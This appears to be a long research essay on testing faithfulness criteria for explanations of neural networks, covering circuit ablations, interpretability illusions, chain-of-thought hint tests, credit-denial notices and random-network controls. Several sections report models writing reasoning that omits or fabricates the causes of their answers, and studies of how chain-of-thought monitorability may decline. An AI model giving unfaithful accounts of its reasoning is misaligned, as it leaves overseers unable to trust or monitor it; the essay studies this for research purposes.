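Gao and Gao report that no single reader or brake is necessary. In Qwen, removing one reader lowers the margin by at most 0.09 nats, and removing the most important head of any kind changes it by 0.14. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing any one of the 288 late heads they tested changes the margin by at most 0.12 nats. A researcher who kept only heads with an effect of at least 0.15 nats would be left with no circuit.

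Removing these heads in groups, however, changed the margin far more than removing random heads did. Removing 24 of Llama's brakes raised the margin by 1.90 nats, compared with 0.12 for 24 random heads. Removing 20 of its readers lowered it by 0.56 nats, while removing 20 random heads had no effect.

Gao and Gao explain this with a bound. No head in Qwen directly adds more than 0.2 nats to the answer, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads (1.3/0.2 = 6.5). In practice, the model uses many more. When Gao and Gao changed the class of the new sentence, 14 heads produced half of the direct change in the answer and 46 produced 80 per cent.

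Each head here makes a small contribution to a sum, and none is enough by itself, unlike in overdetermination. The readers are also not interchangeable. Removing 17 of the 20 lowered the margin by 0.89 nats on the second kind of label, and quadrupling the output of the other three still left it 0.46 nats below normal. Multiplying their output by eight made things worse.

Plain minimality with a fixed cutoff rejects the accepted explanation because the cutoff applies to heads one at a time. Gao and Gao instead test whole groups against random groups of the same size, on prompts they had not used to select the heads. This avoids the false rejection but is less strict, since a group of 20 can pass even if several of its heads do nothing. Gao and Gao did not run subset-relative minimality, which might show whether each reader head matters once enough of the others are removed.

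The choice of units also affects how sparse a circuit looks. Arora and colleagues studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, using individual neurons in the MLP layers as units. About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores on sufficiency and on a simplified test of completeness. When they took the units from the layers' outputs instead, the circuits were about a hundred times larger. The simplified test could miss large gaps in completeness, since Wang and colleagues found the largest gaps in the indirect-object circuit only when they searched for damaging subsets.

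### Heads or connections

The sufficiency tests on the indirect-object circuit and the in-context learning circuit keep whole heads and everything those heads send to other parts of the model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (June 2026) calls this "source-level" evaluation. The stricter "edge-level" version keeps only the connections that the explanation names.

The researchers extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for the task of continuing a repeated sequence. Given "A B C D … A B C", for example, the model should output "D". An automated search removed connections one at a time when doing so barely changed the output. The researchers ran this search three times each on rare words, common words and mixtures of the two.

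They then tested the connections shared by the circuits for every kind of word. Accuracy ranged across models from 12 to 62 per cent with only those connections in place, and from 51 to 99 per cent under source-level evaluation, which keeps every outgoing connection from the same components. The gap was 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. Source-level evaluation can therefore make a badly incomplete diagram look almost perfect, which is a false acceptance if the diagram is meant to show all the connections that matter.

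Edge-level evaluation doesn't identify a single correct diagram either. In the largest model, only 21 to 27 per cent of connections recurred in all three circuits for the same kind of word. But across the five models, circuits worked about as well on one another's test data as on their own, with accuracy between 99.0 and 101.7 per cent of the original. The search removes connections the model can do without, and because many alternative routes are available, small differences in the data determine which connections remain. A criterion that required the same connections every time would reject nearly all of these circuits.

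Gao and Gao name their heads and then test some of the connections separately. To see whether the readers pass their results to the copiers, they replaced the outputs of 20 readers in Qwen with the outputs those heads would have had if one example had belonged to the other class. This reproduced about 60 per cent of the effect of changing the example. They then kept the late attention heads from responding, and after that the late MLP layers too. The results suggest that about a quarter to a third of the readers' effect passes through late attention heads, about 40 per cent or somewhat less passes through late MLP layers, and the rest reaches the output directly. An arrow from readers to copiers is correct for Qwen, but an explanation with only that arrow would miss most of the effect. In Llama, the same experiment found no sign that the readers' effect depended on this relay.

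### A search that found almost no backups

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, reported in July that tests of necessity worked well on a different task. Such tests would be of little use if every trained model had spare mechanisms. They gave four models sentence beginnings such as "The bridge was inspected by the", which calls for a person, and "The bridge was flooded by the", which calls for something like a storm. In each model, they looked for the smallest circuit that preserved at least 85 per cent of the difference between the two kinds of sentence.

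Removing only the 20 highest-ranked connections left less than 10 per cent of the behaviour in every model. Every other set of 20 the researchers tried left at least 58 per cent. They then removed each full circuit and searched the rest of the model for a replacement, but the best one recovered less than 0.05 per cent of the behaviour. When they removed only the top 20 connections, replacements recovered between 1.6 and 5.6 per cent.

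One of the four models was GPT-2 small, the same model in which Wang and colleagues found eight backup heads. The location of the damage may explain some of the difference. Wang and colleagues removed the heads that perform the last step, so the backups still received all the information they needed. The most important connections in Punzo and colleagues' circuits include those that carry the input into the first MLP layer, where the verb's meaning starts to have its effect. Cutting those connections deprives any backup for a later step of the information it needs.

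Punzo and colleagues also warn that their search could miss redundancy spread over many connections, or a backup that appears only with other data or another measure. Their result is therefore good evidence against a second compact circuit for this task, but weaker evidence that no later part of the model could compensate for more limited damage.

### Are dormant pathways an illusion?

A backup head is a pathway that is dormant in ordinary runs but becomes active under ablation. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue that interchange interventions can also activate dormant pathways, and that this may be the only reason a model's output changes exactly as an explanation predicts. They call this an interpretability illusion. They don't reject interchange interventions, but they think researchers need further evidence before concluding that the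 model normally uses the part they changed.

The dispute is easiest to follow in a small example of theirs, which Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, analyse in detail. A network copies its input x to its output through three hidden units. Units 1 and 3 are always equal to x, and unit 2 is always 0. The output is

output = 0 × unit 1 + 2 × unit 2 + 1 × unit 3

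Only unit 3 contributes in any ordinary run, so the accepted explanation is that unit 3 carries x. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. We can replace either the value of unit 3 or the sum of units 1 and 2 with its value from the source run. Replacing the sum raises it from 1 to 5, and the intervention does this by adding 2 to each unit.

| Run | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
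|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run, x = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary run, x = 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Swap unit 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Swap the sum of units 1 and 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Both swaps change the output to 5, as if each had replaced the network's record of x. But the second works by switching on unit 2, which is otherwise always off. Unit 1 varies with x, but the output does not depend on it.

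#### A test that rejects the accepted answer

As Wu and colleagues describe it, Makelov and colleagues' test splits the direction we are changing into a part that affects the next layer and a part that doesn't. We then repeat the swap using only the first part. If the effect is much smaller than before, the original success was an illusion.

Wu and colleagues apply this test to unit 3, which Makelov and colleagues regard as the obviously correct answer. When the swap uses only the readable part, it raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. That is 20 per cent of the full effect, so the accepted explanation counts as an illusion under the test. The suspicious direction, the sum of units 1 and 2, does better, with an output of 2.6, or 40 per cent of the effect.

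The counterexample depends on whether the readable part is rescaled to a length of 1. According to Wu and colleagues, Makelov and colleagues' code does this, which they say makes the false rejection worse. In this network, however, rescaling removes the false rejection. The output reaches 5 for both directions, so the test accepts both. It no longer rejects unit 3, but it doesn't detect the dormant pathway either. Because the network has only one output, the readable parts of all directions differ only in length, so the network is too simple to show how well the rescaled test works on a real model.

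Wu and colleagues' broader argument doesn't depend on the rescaling. A layer's activity varies with the input, and some of that variation usually has no effect on the next layer. A direction that faithfully captures the variation will therefore usually include a part that has no effect. If including such a part were enough to make an explanation illusory, many ordinary interchange interventions on single components would count as illusory too.

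Wu and colleagues also doubt that Makelov and colleagues found illusions in real models. In the GPT-2 experiment with the sentence about Mary and John, swapping a direction inside an MLP layer produced the intended name at most 4.2 per cent of the time. Makelov and colleagues relied instead on how far the swap reduced the model's preference for the original name. Wu and colleagues regard a 4 per cent success rate as a failure to find anything, so they see no convincing explanation to expose as an illusion.

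#### What the intervention is supposed to show

Changing the sum of units 1 and 2 controls the output, and Wu and colleagues are right to call this a fact about the network. But the network does not normally use that sum to copy x. Interchange intervention accuracy gives the same perfect score to the claim that changing the sum controls the output and the claim that the network normally uses the sum to copy x, so Makelov and colleagues are right to ask for more evidence before anyone makes the second claim.

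Deciding what the evidence should be is harder. A rule against any intervention that creates activity the network never produces by itself would reject the right answer, because units 1 and 3 are always equal in ordinary runs and swapping unit 3 alone makes them differ. A narrower rule would only require each unit to stay within its normal range. This would allow the swap of unit 3 and exclude the other swap, which sets unit 2 to 2, a value it never normally takes. But the narrower rule works only if single units are the right parts to examine, and in trained networks they often aren't.

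## Explanations in use: written reasoning and credit-denial notices

A circuit diagram can include hundreds of attention heads, but most explanations that people rely on are a few sentences long. They omit some causes by design, so a criterion that requires completeness will reject nearly all of them. Two examples are the reasoning that language models write before they answer and the notices that American lenders must send to people they refuse credit.

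### The hint test

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before giving an answer. People read it to learn why the model answered as it did, but the text need not match the computation behind the answer. Researchers often check it by planting a hint:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that favours a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
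3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to C.
4. Count the reasoning as faithful if it acknowledges the hint and as unfaithful if it doesn't.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) credits the method to a 2023 paper by Turpin and colleagues. Some of their prompts contained examples whose answers followed a positional pattern, and others attributed an answer to an authority. These cues changed the models' answers, but the models never mentioned them in their reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent.

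Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with downloadable weights. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and Young checked the reasoning in two ways. One was to ask another model, Claude Sonnet 4, whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other was to search for telltale words and send unclear cases to a panel of three models. The first method found acknowledgement in 69.7 per cent of cases and the second in 82.6 per cent. These are the rates for six of the models:

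| Model | Single judge | Word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% | 66.5% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models by the second method but seventh by the first. DeepSeek-R1's rate is nearly twice what Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model itself may have changed. A rate therefore depends on the hint and the judge as well as the model.

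A model can also fail the test for not mentioning a hint that had no influence on its answer. Young asked each question only once without a hint. If a model was nearly undecided, any change to the prompt might have changed its answer, and the new answer would sometimes have matched the hint by chance.

A rough word search found acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the models' reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress what they have recognised. But the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, so some final answers may have been too short to discuss the hint.

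### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A network's computation is spread across many parts, so any account of it in ordinary sentences has to leave most of it out, but the omissions don't make the rest of the account false. They argue that failing to mention a hint doesn't prove that written reasoning is unfaithful, though they don't claim that all written reasoning is faithful.

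They first reproduced the usual result with three small models, three sets of questions and three kinds of hint: a professor's opinion, an answer hidden in metadata, and black squares marking an option. In every combination, the hint test classified at least 80 per cent of the reasoning as unfaithful. They then ran three more experiments.

Zaman and Srivastava applied two more tests to the reasoning that had failed. One replaces the reasoning with three dots and checks whether the answer changes. In many settings, more than 20 per cent of the failed texts passed this test, and in one setting up to 60 per cent did. The other test trains the model to forget a single step of the reasoning and checks whether its answer changes. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the texts that could be tested this way passed, whatever the hint. Both tests show that the reasoning affects the answer, but not that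 it names the answer's causes, since a misleading argument can affect the answer too.

**Repeated sampling.** They generated 128 responses to each question and kept the *n* responses that switched to the hinted answer. If *c* of these acknowledge the hint, the probability that at least one of *k* responses does so is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. With the professor's opinion, this rose to nearly 0.9 at k = 16 for Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 0.5 for the other two models. With metadata or black squares, it hardly rose. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness, because a larger budget brings out the missing hint.

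This is the weakest of the three experiments. Generating more responses doesn't give any one response more room, and faithful@k can't fall as k increases. Suppose a model acknowledges the hint at random in 13 per cent of its responses. The probability that at least one of 16 does so is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 0.89, but users normally read only one response. Zaman and Srivastava reply that random acknowledgement would produce similar growth for every kind of hint. But if a model almost never acknowledges metadata, for whatever reason, the curve for metadata will stay flat.

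**Mediation.** The third experiment separates two ways a hint can change an answer. Let p(x, c) be the probability of the hinted answer, given question x and reasoning c. Let x′ be the question with the hint, and let c′ be the reasoning the model wrote in response to x′.

direct effect = p(x′, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c′) − p(x, c)

The direct effect is measured by adding the hint but keeping the old reasoning, and the indirect effect by removing the hint but keeping the reasoning it produced. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was reliably different from zero for all three models on all three sets of questions, even though the reasoning didn't mention the professor.

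This is good evidence that the reasoning affected the answer and wasn't just added after the hint had fixed it. It doesn't show that the reasoning accurately explained why the model gave that answer. If a hint leads a model to write a one-sided argument for C, the argument may well be what raises the probability of C, but a reader would still not know why the argument was one-sided.

The model used to check whether the reasoning mentioned a hint was also poor. It found only 31 per cent of the acknowledgements that Zaman and Srivastava identified by hand, so some of the reasoning labelled unfaithful did acknowledge the hint. They repeated the first experiment using only texts that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions didn't change.

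### When an omission misleads

The best argument for the hint test is that it concerns a decisive cause, since the model chose a different answer without the hint. Someone who reads a page of argument for C that never mentions the professor will wrongly expect the model to answer C even if the professor's opinion is removed. Leaving out one of a thousand small influences wouldn't mislead anyone this way.

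In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) judge explanations by whether they help predict what a model will do when the prompt changes. In one case, Gemma 3 27B described a short function, `randomNum(max, min)`, and gave the wrong output range in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the parameters to `a` and `b`, the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30. An explanation that discussed only the arithmetic would lead a programmer to expect the same mistake after the renaming.

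It isn't always clear whether a case is an omission or a misstatement. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a classification of deceptive behaviour in language models, separates fabricated reasons from omitted ones and from arguments that play down opposing considerations. It classifies Turpin and colleagues' cases as fabrication, because the models wrote elaborate justifications for answers that superficial features of the prompt had determined. Zaman and Srivastava would call many such explanations incomplete.

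Which description is right depends on whether the stated reasons also influenced the answer. If they did, and the text presents them as only some of the reasons, the hint test wrongly rejects it. If the text implies that they were enough, the rejection is correct, because the model reached a different answer without the hint. If the stated reasons had no influence, the text is wrong about them whether or not it mentions the hint.

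Passing the test is not strong evidence of faithfulness either. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method that improved results by 35 percentage points on planted hints but by only 2 points on ordinary benchmark questions. A model may learn to acknowledge the kinds of hints researchers plant but still omit other causes.

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend against relying on written reasoning alone to understand a model, though they think it is still useful for communication and monitoring. Zaman and Srivastava also want additional checks, so the two groups disagree less about practice than their papers' titles suggest. Their main disagreement is over how much an omission from the written reasoning proves.

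### Evidence for each variable

Reading an explanation can't settle whether a cause it omits influenced it. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, September 2026) made this argument about explanations that models give *after* answering. In three small models, a one-sentence cue saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, but only 0.4 to 6.4 per cent of the explanations mentioned the cue. The computation that produces the explanation may not use the cue, or it may use the cue without naming it, and the text could be the same in both cases.

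Intervening on the model's internal activity can help, but the results are easy to misread. Eftekharizadeh therefore proposes a standard of evidence for each variable. Researchers should pair every intervention with a control that is as similar as possible but carries no information about the variable in question, and count only the difference:

specificity = effect of the intervention − effect of its control

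In one experiment, Eftekharizadeh copied internal activity from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation, which had an effect of 0.194. Copying activity from a run in which the expert had chosen a *different* option had an effect of 0.189, so nearly all of the effect came from inserting outside activity, whatever the expert had chosen.

In another experiment, the researcher looked for a direction in the model's activity that represented the cue. In Llama-3.2-3B, one direction predicted the cue very well, and removing it had more effect than removing a random direction. But removing a direction fitted to scrambled labels produced 61 to 76 per cent of the same effect. None of the three main models met the standard. A fourth met it on one measure, but its cue intervention made changes about three times as large as one control's and twelve times as large as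 the other's.

When an intervention fails, researchers conclude only that use of the cue is "not established", since the model might use it in a way nobody tested. This avoids wrongly rejecting an explanation just because it doesn't mention the cue. But researchers can test only for variables they already suspect, and they need access to the model's internal activity.

Such access may not help much yet. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI agent three tools for reading a model's internal activity and asked it to predict the effects of changing the prompt. On both models they studied, the agent did no better with any of the tools than with the transcript alone.

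Written reasoning may also become less informative. Jeffrey Wang, Aiden Low and colleagues (2026) find in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that better pretraining helps models solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Reinforcement learning can also increase their control over what they write. As models become able to do more without writing it down, the absence of a cause from the text becomes weaker evidence that it played no part in the answer.

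### The principal reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, a lender that refuses someone credit must send an "adverse action notice" stating the principal reasons. Congress introduced the requirement in 1976, and a rule called Regulation B implements it. Shanklin and colleagues set out what the official interpretation of the rule requires:

- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
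- The lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.
- The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

A notice can therefore be correct without describing a mechanism or listing every influence. A notice would fail attribution completeness if its reasons didn't account for the applicant's whole score, and it would contain almost nothing that causal abstraction could test.

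Credit-denial notices are meant to discourage discrimination, since a lender who has to state the real basis of a decision is less likely to use a forbidden one. They are also meant to help applicants improve their applications or correct errors in their records.

#### The bank's procedure

Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose the reasons when a complex model makes the decision, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. The procedure works as follows:

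1. Group related inputs into factors that an applicant can understand. For example, several measures of credit history might form one factor.
2. Choose the profile of an approved applicant as a reference.
3. Calculate each factor's contribution, which is its Shapley value with the reference profile as the baseline.
4. Name the factors with the largest contributions.

The score is the log-odds of default, so a higher score counts against the applicant. If every notice names the same number of factors, the procedure chooses the notice whose factors have the highest mean contribution. Shanklin and colleagues show that this ranking is equivalent to a faithfulness criterion in their general formula. They then ask which of its choices the law and the purposes of the notice support.

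They think the setting justifies a reference close to the standard for approval. The notice has to explain why the lender refused the loan instead of approving it, and one example in the official interpretation compares the applicant with people who only just passed. Such a comparison also shows applicants where they fell short. The bank's procedure allows this reference, but the researchers' illustration uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile on every input. The lender might then tell an applicant that their income was too low, even though many approved applicants earned no more.

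#### Dividing a joint effect

It is less clear how a notice should treat factors that matter only in combination. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high utilisation (using a large share of the available credit) add 4 to the score only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently.

| Factor | Shapley contribution | Fall in score if corrected alone |
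|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons will name late payments and inquiries. Suppose the utilisation figure was wrong and the applicant's score is 3.5 above the cutoff. Correcting the figure would be enough for approval, but the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

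Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this problem but create others. The four effects add up to 13.5, although the applicant's score is only 9.5 above the reference, because the joint effect counts twice. If the penalty of 4 applied when *either* factor was bad, correcting just one would not remove it, so the ranking would attribute the penalty to neither.

The Shapley contributions are the same in both versions, just as integrated gradients gave A and B half each in both the AND and the OR system. Two applicants could therefore receive the same notice even though correcting the utilisation figure would remove the whole penalty for one and none of it for the other.

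Sufficiency and comprehensiveness also give different results for the original example. Keeping the applicant's values for only two factors raises the score most, by 5.5, when those factors are late payments and inquiries. Correcting two factors lowers it most, by 7, when they are utilisation and late payments. The bank's notice is therefore best on sufficiency but not on comprehensiveness.

Shanklin and colleagues leave this choice open. Dividing a joint effect avoids counting it twice, but the law doesn't require lenders to report how much each factor contributed, and an applicant may care more about what would change the decision. Fixing the number of reasons also needs a defence, because if three factors were principal reasons, a notice that names only two breaks the rule against omitting a principal reason.

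### What a reader may infer from silence

Under the rules for credit notices, lenders may not leave out a principal reason for a denial, so applicants can infer that a factor missing from the notice wasn't a principal reason. If it was one, the notice is misleading even if every reason it lists is true. But applicants can't infer that a missing factor had no influence, or that correcting it wouldn't help.

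No such rule applies to a model's written reasoning, so what readers can infer when it omits a possible cause depends on how often the model mentions causes that mattered. The hint test helps estimate this rate, even when it can't show that a particular text is unfaithful. Suppose a hint decides the answer in half of all cases, and the model never acknowledges a hint that made no difference. With DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale's acknowledgement rate of 89.9 per cent, the probability that the hint was decisive falls from 50 per cent to about 9 per cent when the reasoning doesn't acknowledge it. With Seed-1.6-Flash's rate of 39.7 per cent, it falls only to about 38 per cent.

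The same calculation gives different results for different causes. Across Young's 12 models, the single judge found that the models acknowledged the hint in 79.4 per cent of cases when it was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but in only 35.5 per cent when it was presented as the model's own earlier answer. A model's failure to mention the hint is therefore fairly good evidence that a stolen answer key didn't decide its answer, but poor evidence that a supposed earlier answer didn't.

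## How to test a criterion

When a criterion rejects an accepted explanation, its defenders can reject the counterexample, find hidden structure in the explanation or change the criterion. The choice depends on how much one case should count, which philosophers have long disagreed about. Researchers can also build systems whose workings they know and measure how often a criterion is wrong about them.

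### How much a counterexample should count

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap thought a formal definition could depart from ordinary use if we gained enough by it. He called this method "explication" and defined it in 1950 as transforming an inexact, prescientific concept into a new, exact one (quoted in De Benedetto 2023). The new concept should be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful and simple. For example, people once used the word "fish" for animals that live in water, including whales, but zoologists adopted a narrower concept because it supports many more general truths.

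The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* explains that similarity keeps the new concept relevant, while the other three aims make the replacement worthwhile. Simplicity matters only when we choose between candidates that meet the other aims.

On this view, a faithfulness criterion may reject a few accepted explanations if it has other benefits. Circuit completeness rejects some small circuits that reproduce a model's behaviour, but it can reveal backup components that a sufficiency test misses. Strict faithfulness for injective graph networks is exact and simple, but for predictions about a whole graph it accepts only the whole graph, so it cannot help compare explanations of those predictions. But Carnap did not say how to weigh the four aims against each other, so people can still disagree about whether a criterion's benefits justify its false rejections.

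In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman proposed adjusting rules and judgments to each other. We give up a rule that leads to an inference we can't accept, and an inference that breaks a rule we can't abandon. John Rawls later called the result "reflective equilibrium". Research on faithfulness has examples of both. Méloux and colleagues dropped the comparison of Sobol indices because it rejected sound explanations, while Redwood Research revised its explanation of repeated sequences when causal scrubbing gave it a low score. But two groups could reach different equilibria, and a group could make its rules and judgments agree while both were wrong.

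Weatherson (2003), in *What Good are Counterexamples?*, observes that philosophers treat counterexamples differently in different fields. In ethics, cases in which maximising happiness seems wrong count against utilitarianism, but few people think one such case refutes it. In debates about knowledge and causation, philosophers usually abandon a theory that gets a case wrong.

Weatherson's main example is the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. Suppose you read the right time from a clock that, unknown to you, stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Your belief is true and justified, but most philosophers would say that you don't know the time. Weatherson thinks it possible, though perhaps not likely, that the theory is right and this intuition is wrong. The best theory is the one that does best on balance at four tests:

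- It agrees with most of our intuitions about cases.
- It has few unacceptable theoretical consequences.
- It picks out something theoretically important, and explains it in theoretically important terms.
- It is simple.

A counterexample counts less against a criterion if the intuition behind it is weak, if the case is obscure or fantastic, or if we can explain why people would have the intuition even if it were wrong. In *Explaining Away Intuitions*, Ichikawa warns that philosophers have sometimes underestimated how hard it is to explain an intuition away, and have often exaggerated how much doing so matters.

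By these standards, the OR system is a serious counterexample to plain minimality. It is simple, and someone who built it with two working units could hardly be mistaken about there being two. The efficient-coding account of neurons is a weaker counterexample to the requirement that models map onto mechanisms, because a mechanist can say that the account answers a related question and only seems to explain how neurons work.

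Weatherson also discusses an argument by Robert Cummins that we shouldn't trust intuitions because we can't calibrate them. Galileo's contemporaries could check a telescope by pointing it at distant mountains on Earth, then going to look at them. We have no comparable way to check our intuitions about knowledge. Ernest Sosa objected that we can't calibrate perception as a whole either. Weatherson replies that we can at least use sight to check touch, but it is hard to see how one kind of intuition could check another.

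This problem is less serious for faithfulness, because we can first test a criterion on a network whose workings we know. We can compare the criterion's results with the network's design, and then use the criterion on a network that nobody designed. The second step still assumes that the two networks are similar enough, just as Galileo had to assume that his telescope worked the same way on the moon as on Earth.

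Clark Glymour and colleagues criticised the use of counterexamples more broadly in *Actual Causation: A Stone Soup Essay* (2010). Philosophers usually test a definition of causation on a few small cases, such as Suzy's and Billy's rocks, and revise it when somebody thinks of a new counterexample. But these cases are a tiny fraction of the possibilities. With n on-off causes, there are 2ⁿ combinations of causes, and each can leave the effect on or off, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) possible rules relating the causes to the effect: 16 for two causes, 256 for three, 65,536 for four and about 4.3 billion for five.

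Many of these rules are the same apart from the order of the causes or which state we call "on". Even if we count such rules only once, 616,126 remain for five causes. Glymour and colleagues add that larger cases raise puzzles that don't occur in small ones. They doubt that anyone will find a correct account of causation by collecting cases one at a time, though they don't deny that one exists.

The same argument counts against concluding that a criterion is reliable because no one has thought of a case where it fails. To estimate how often it fails, we need many cases, chosen in a way that doesn't depend on what critics find interesting.

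### Matched pairs

One systematic method is to take a sound explanation, break it in a known way and score both versions. Méloux and colleagues built their 2026 benchmark this way. To judge a criterion, we need to measure both its false rejection rate (the share of sound explanations it rejects) and its false acceptance rate (the share of broken ones it accepts) across many pairs.

Matching sound and broken explanations by system keeps the difficulty of the system the same in both groups. If all the sound explanations were of simple logic circuits and all the broken ones were of turbulent fluids, a criterion could separate them perfectly just by giving worse scores to complicated systems. It can't do this if every system appears in both groups.

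A criterion fails the test if it accepts both the sound explanation and its broken partner, even if it ranks the sound one higher. It may still be useful for choosing between two explanations, but not for deciding whether to rely on either.

The results also depend on which faults are used. Most criteria can detect an explanation with half its parts missing, so crude faults make most criteria look good. A criterion also looks good when the faults match its own definition. For example, if every broken explanation contains an idle part, a minimality test will seem excellent even if it never detects a missing cause. The faults should include mistakes that researchers make in practice.

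### An invented example

Suppose we test two criteria on 50 valid and 50 broken explanations. All the numbers here are invented.

| | Strict criterion | Lenient criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid explanations rejected | 15 of 50 (30%) | 2 of 50 (4%) |
| Broken explanations accepted | 2 of 50 (4%) | 12 of 50 (24%) |
| Total errors | 17 | 14 |

The lenient criterion makes fewer errors, but only because half the explanations in the test are valid. An automated search may produce mostly bad explanations, while a team of experts may propose mostly good ones. If the error rates stay the same, these are the expected results for 1,000 new explanations:

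| Share of valid explanations | Strict: valid rejected + broken accepted | Lenient: valid rejected + broken accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 + 36 = **66** | 4 + 216 = 220 |
| 50% | 150 + 20 = 170 | 20 + 120 = **140** |
| 90% | 270 + 4 = 274 | 36 + 24 = **60** |

When only 10 per cent of the explanations are valid, the lenient criterion accepts 96 valid ones and 216 broken ones, so more than two thirds of those it accepts are broken. The strict criterion accepts 70 valid ones and 36 broken ones.

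The two kinds of error may also have different costs. Let g be the share of valid explanations, R the cost of a false rejection and A the cost of a false acceptance. The expected cost per explanation is

g × (false rejection rate) × R + (1 − g) × (false acceptance rate) × A

The strict criterion has the lower cost when 0.20 × (1 − g) × A is greater than 0.26 × g × R, or equivalently when

A / R > 1.3 × g / (1 − g)

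If half the explanations are valid, the strict criterion is better whenever a false acceptance does more than 1.3 times as much harm as a false rejection. An engineer using an explanation to certify a medical device would probably choose it. If 90 per cent are valid, the strict criterion is better only when a false acceptance does more than 11.7 times as much harm. A researcher who only wants promising ideas to test further might prefer the lenient criterion even if most of the ideas are bad, because a false rejection could end a good line of work.

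Fifty cases of each kind are too few to give precise rates. The strict criterion falsely accepted 2 of 50, which gives an exact 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.5 to 14 per cent. Among 900 broken explanations, that is about 4 to 123 false acceptances. If several pairs come from one system, the estimate is even less certain, because a criterion that fails on one pair is likely to fail on the others.

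### Random networks as a control

Researchers can look for false acceptances even when they have no accepted explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The neuroscientists had run many statistical tests without correcting for how many they ran, so some came out positive by chance.

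The equivalent for AI is to apply a method to a network with random weights, which hasn't learned anything. If the method still finds an explanation, a similar result on the trained network is poor evidence. The paper turns this into a statistical test. Researchers apply the whole method to B random networks as well as the trained one, and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

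If 3 of 100 random networks do as well as the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty random networks are enough to get p below 0.05 if none of them does as well as the trained one.

The paper applies the test to "probes", simple models trained to read some property from a network's internal activity. Probes trained on any layer of BERT, a language model, could tell positive from negative film reviews much better than guessing. But for every layer, their results were statistically indistinguishable from results on the same layer in 100 random versions of the network. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, probes did better on BERT than on the random networks only in the middle layers.

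The other layers can still contain grammatical information, because much of it is already available in the representations of individual words and survives a pass through random layers. A probe's success on a random network is therefore a false acceptance if the claim is that the network has learned to work the information out, but not if the claim is only that the activity contains it.

Different controls test different claims. In an experiment on the locations of places around the world, the paper kept the trained word representations of Pythia-160M, a small language model, and randomised only the layers that process them. The word representations alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in the places' coordinates. This fell to about 38 per cent by the last random layer. The trained network's final layers did significantly better than the random ones, so the comparison shows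 what training the layers added.

Even if the control randomises every weight, up to 5 per cent of random networks can still pass with a cutoff of 0.05. The formula therefore doesn't guarantee the paper's claim that this control rules out every dead-salmon result.

The random-network control can also cause false rejections. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, complicated alignment maps reached an IIA of 100 per cent on random networks. If every random network gets a perfect score, no explanation of the trained network can do better, so p is 1 even for a correct explanation. This version of IIA then can't provide evidence for the explanation, which may still be correct.

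### Reliability and sampling error

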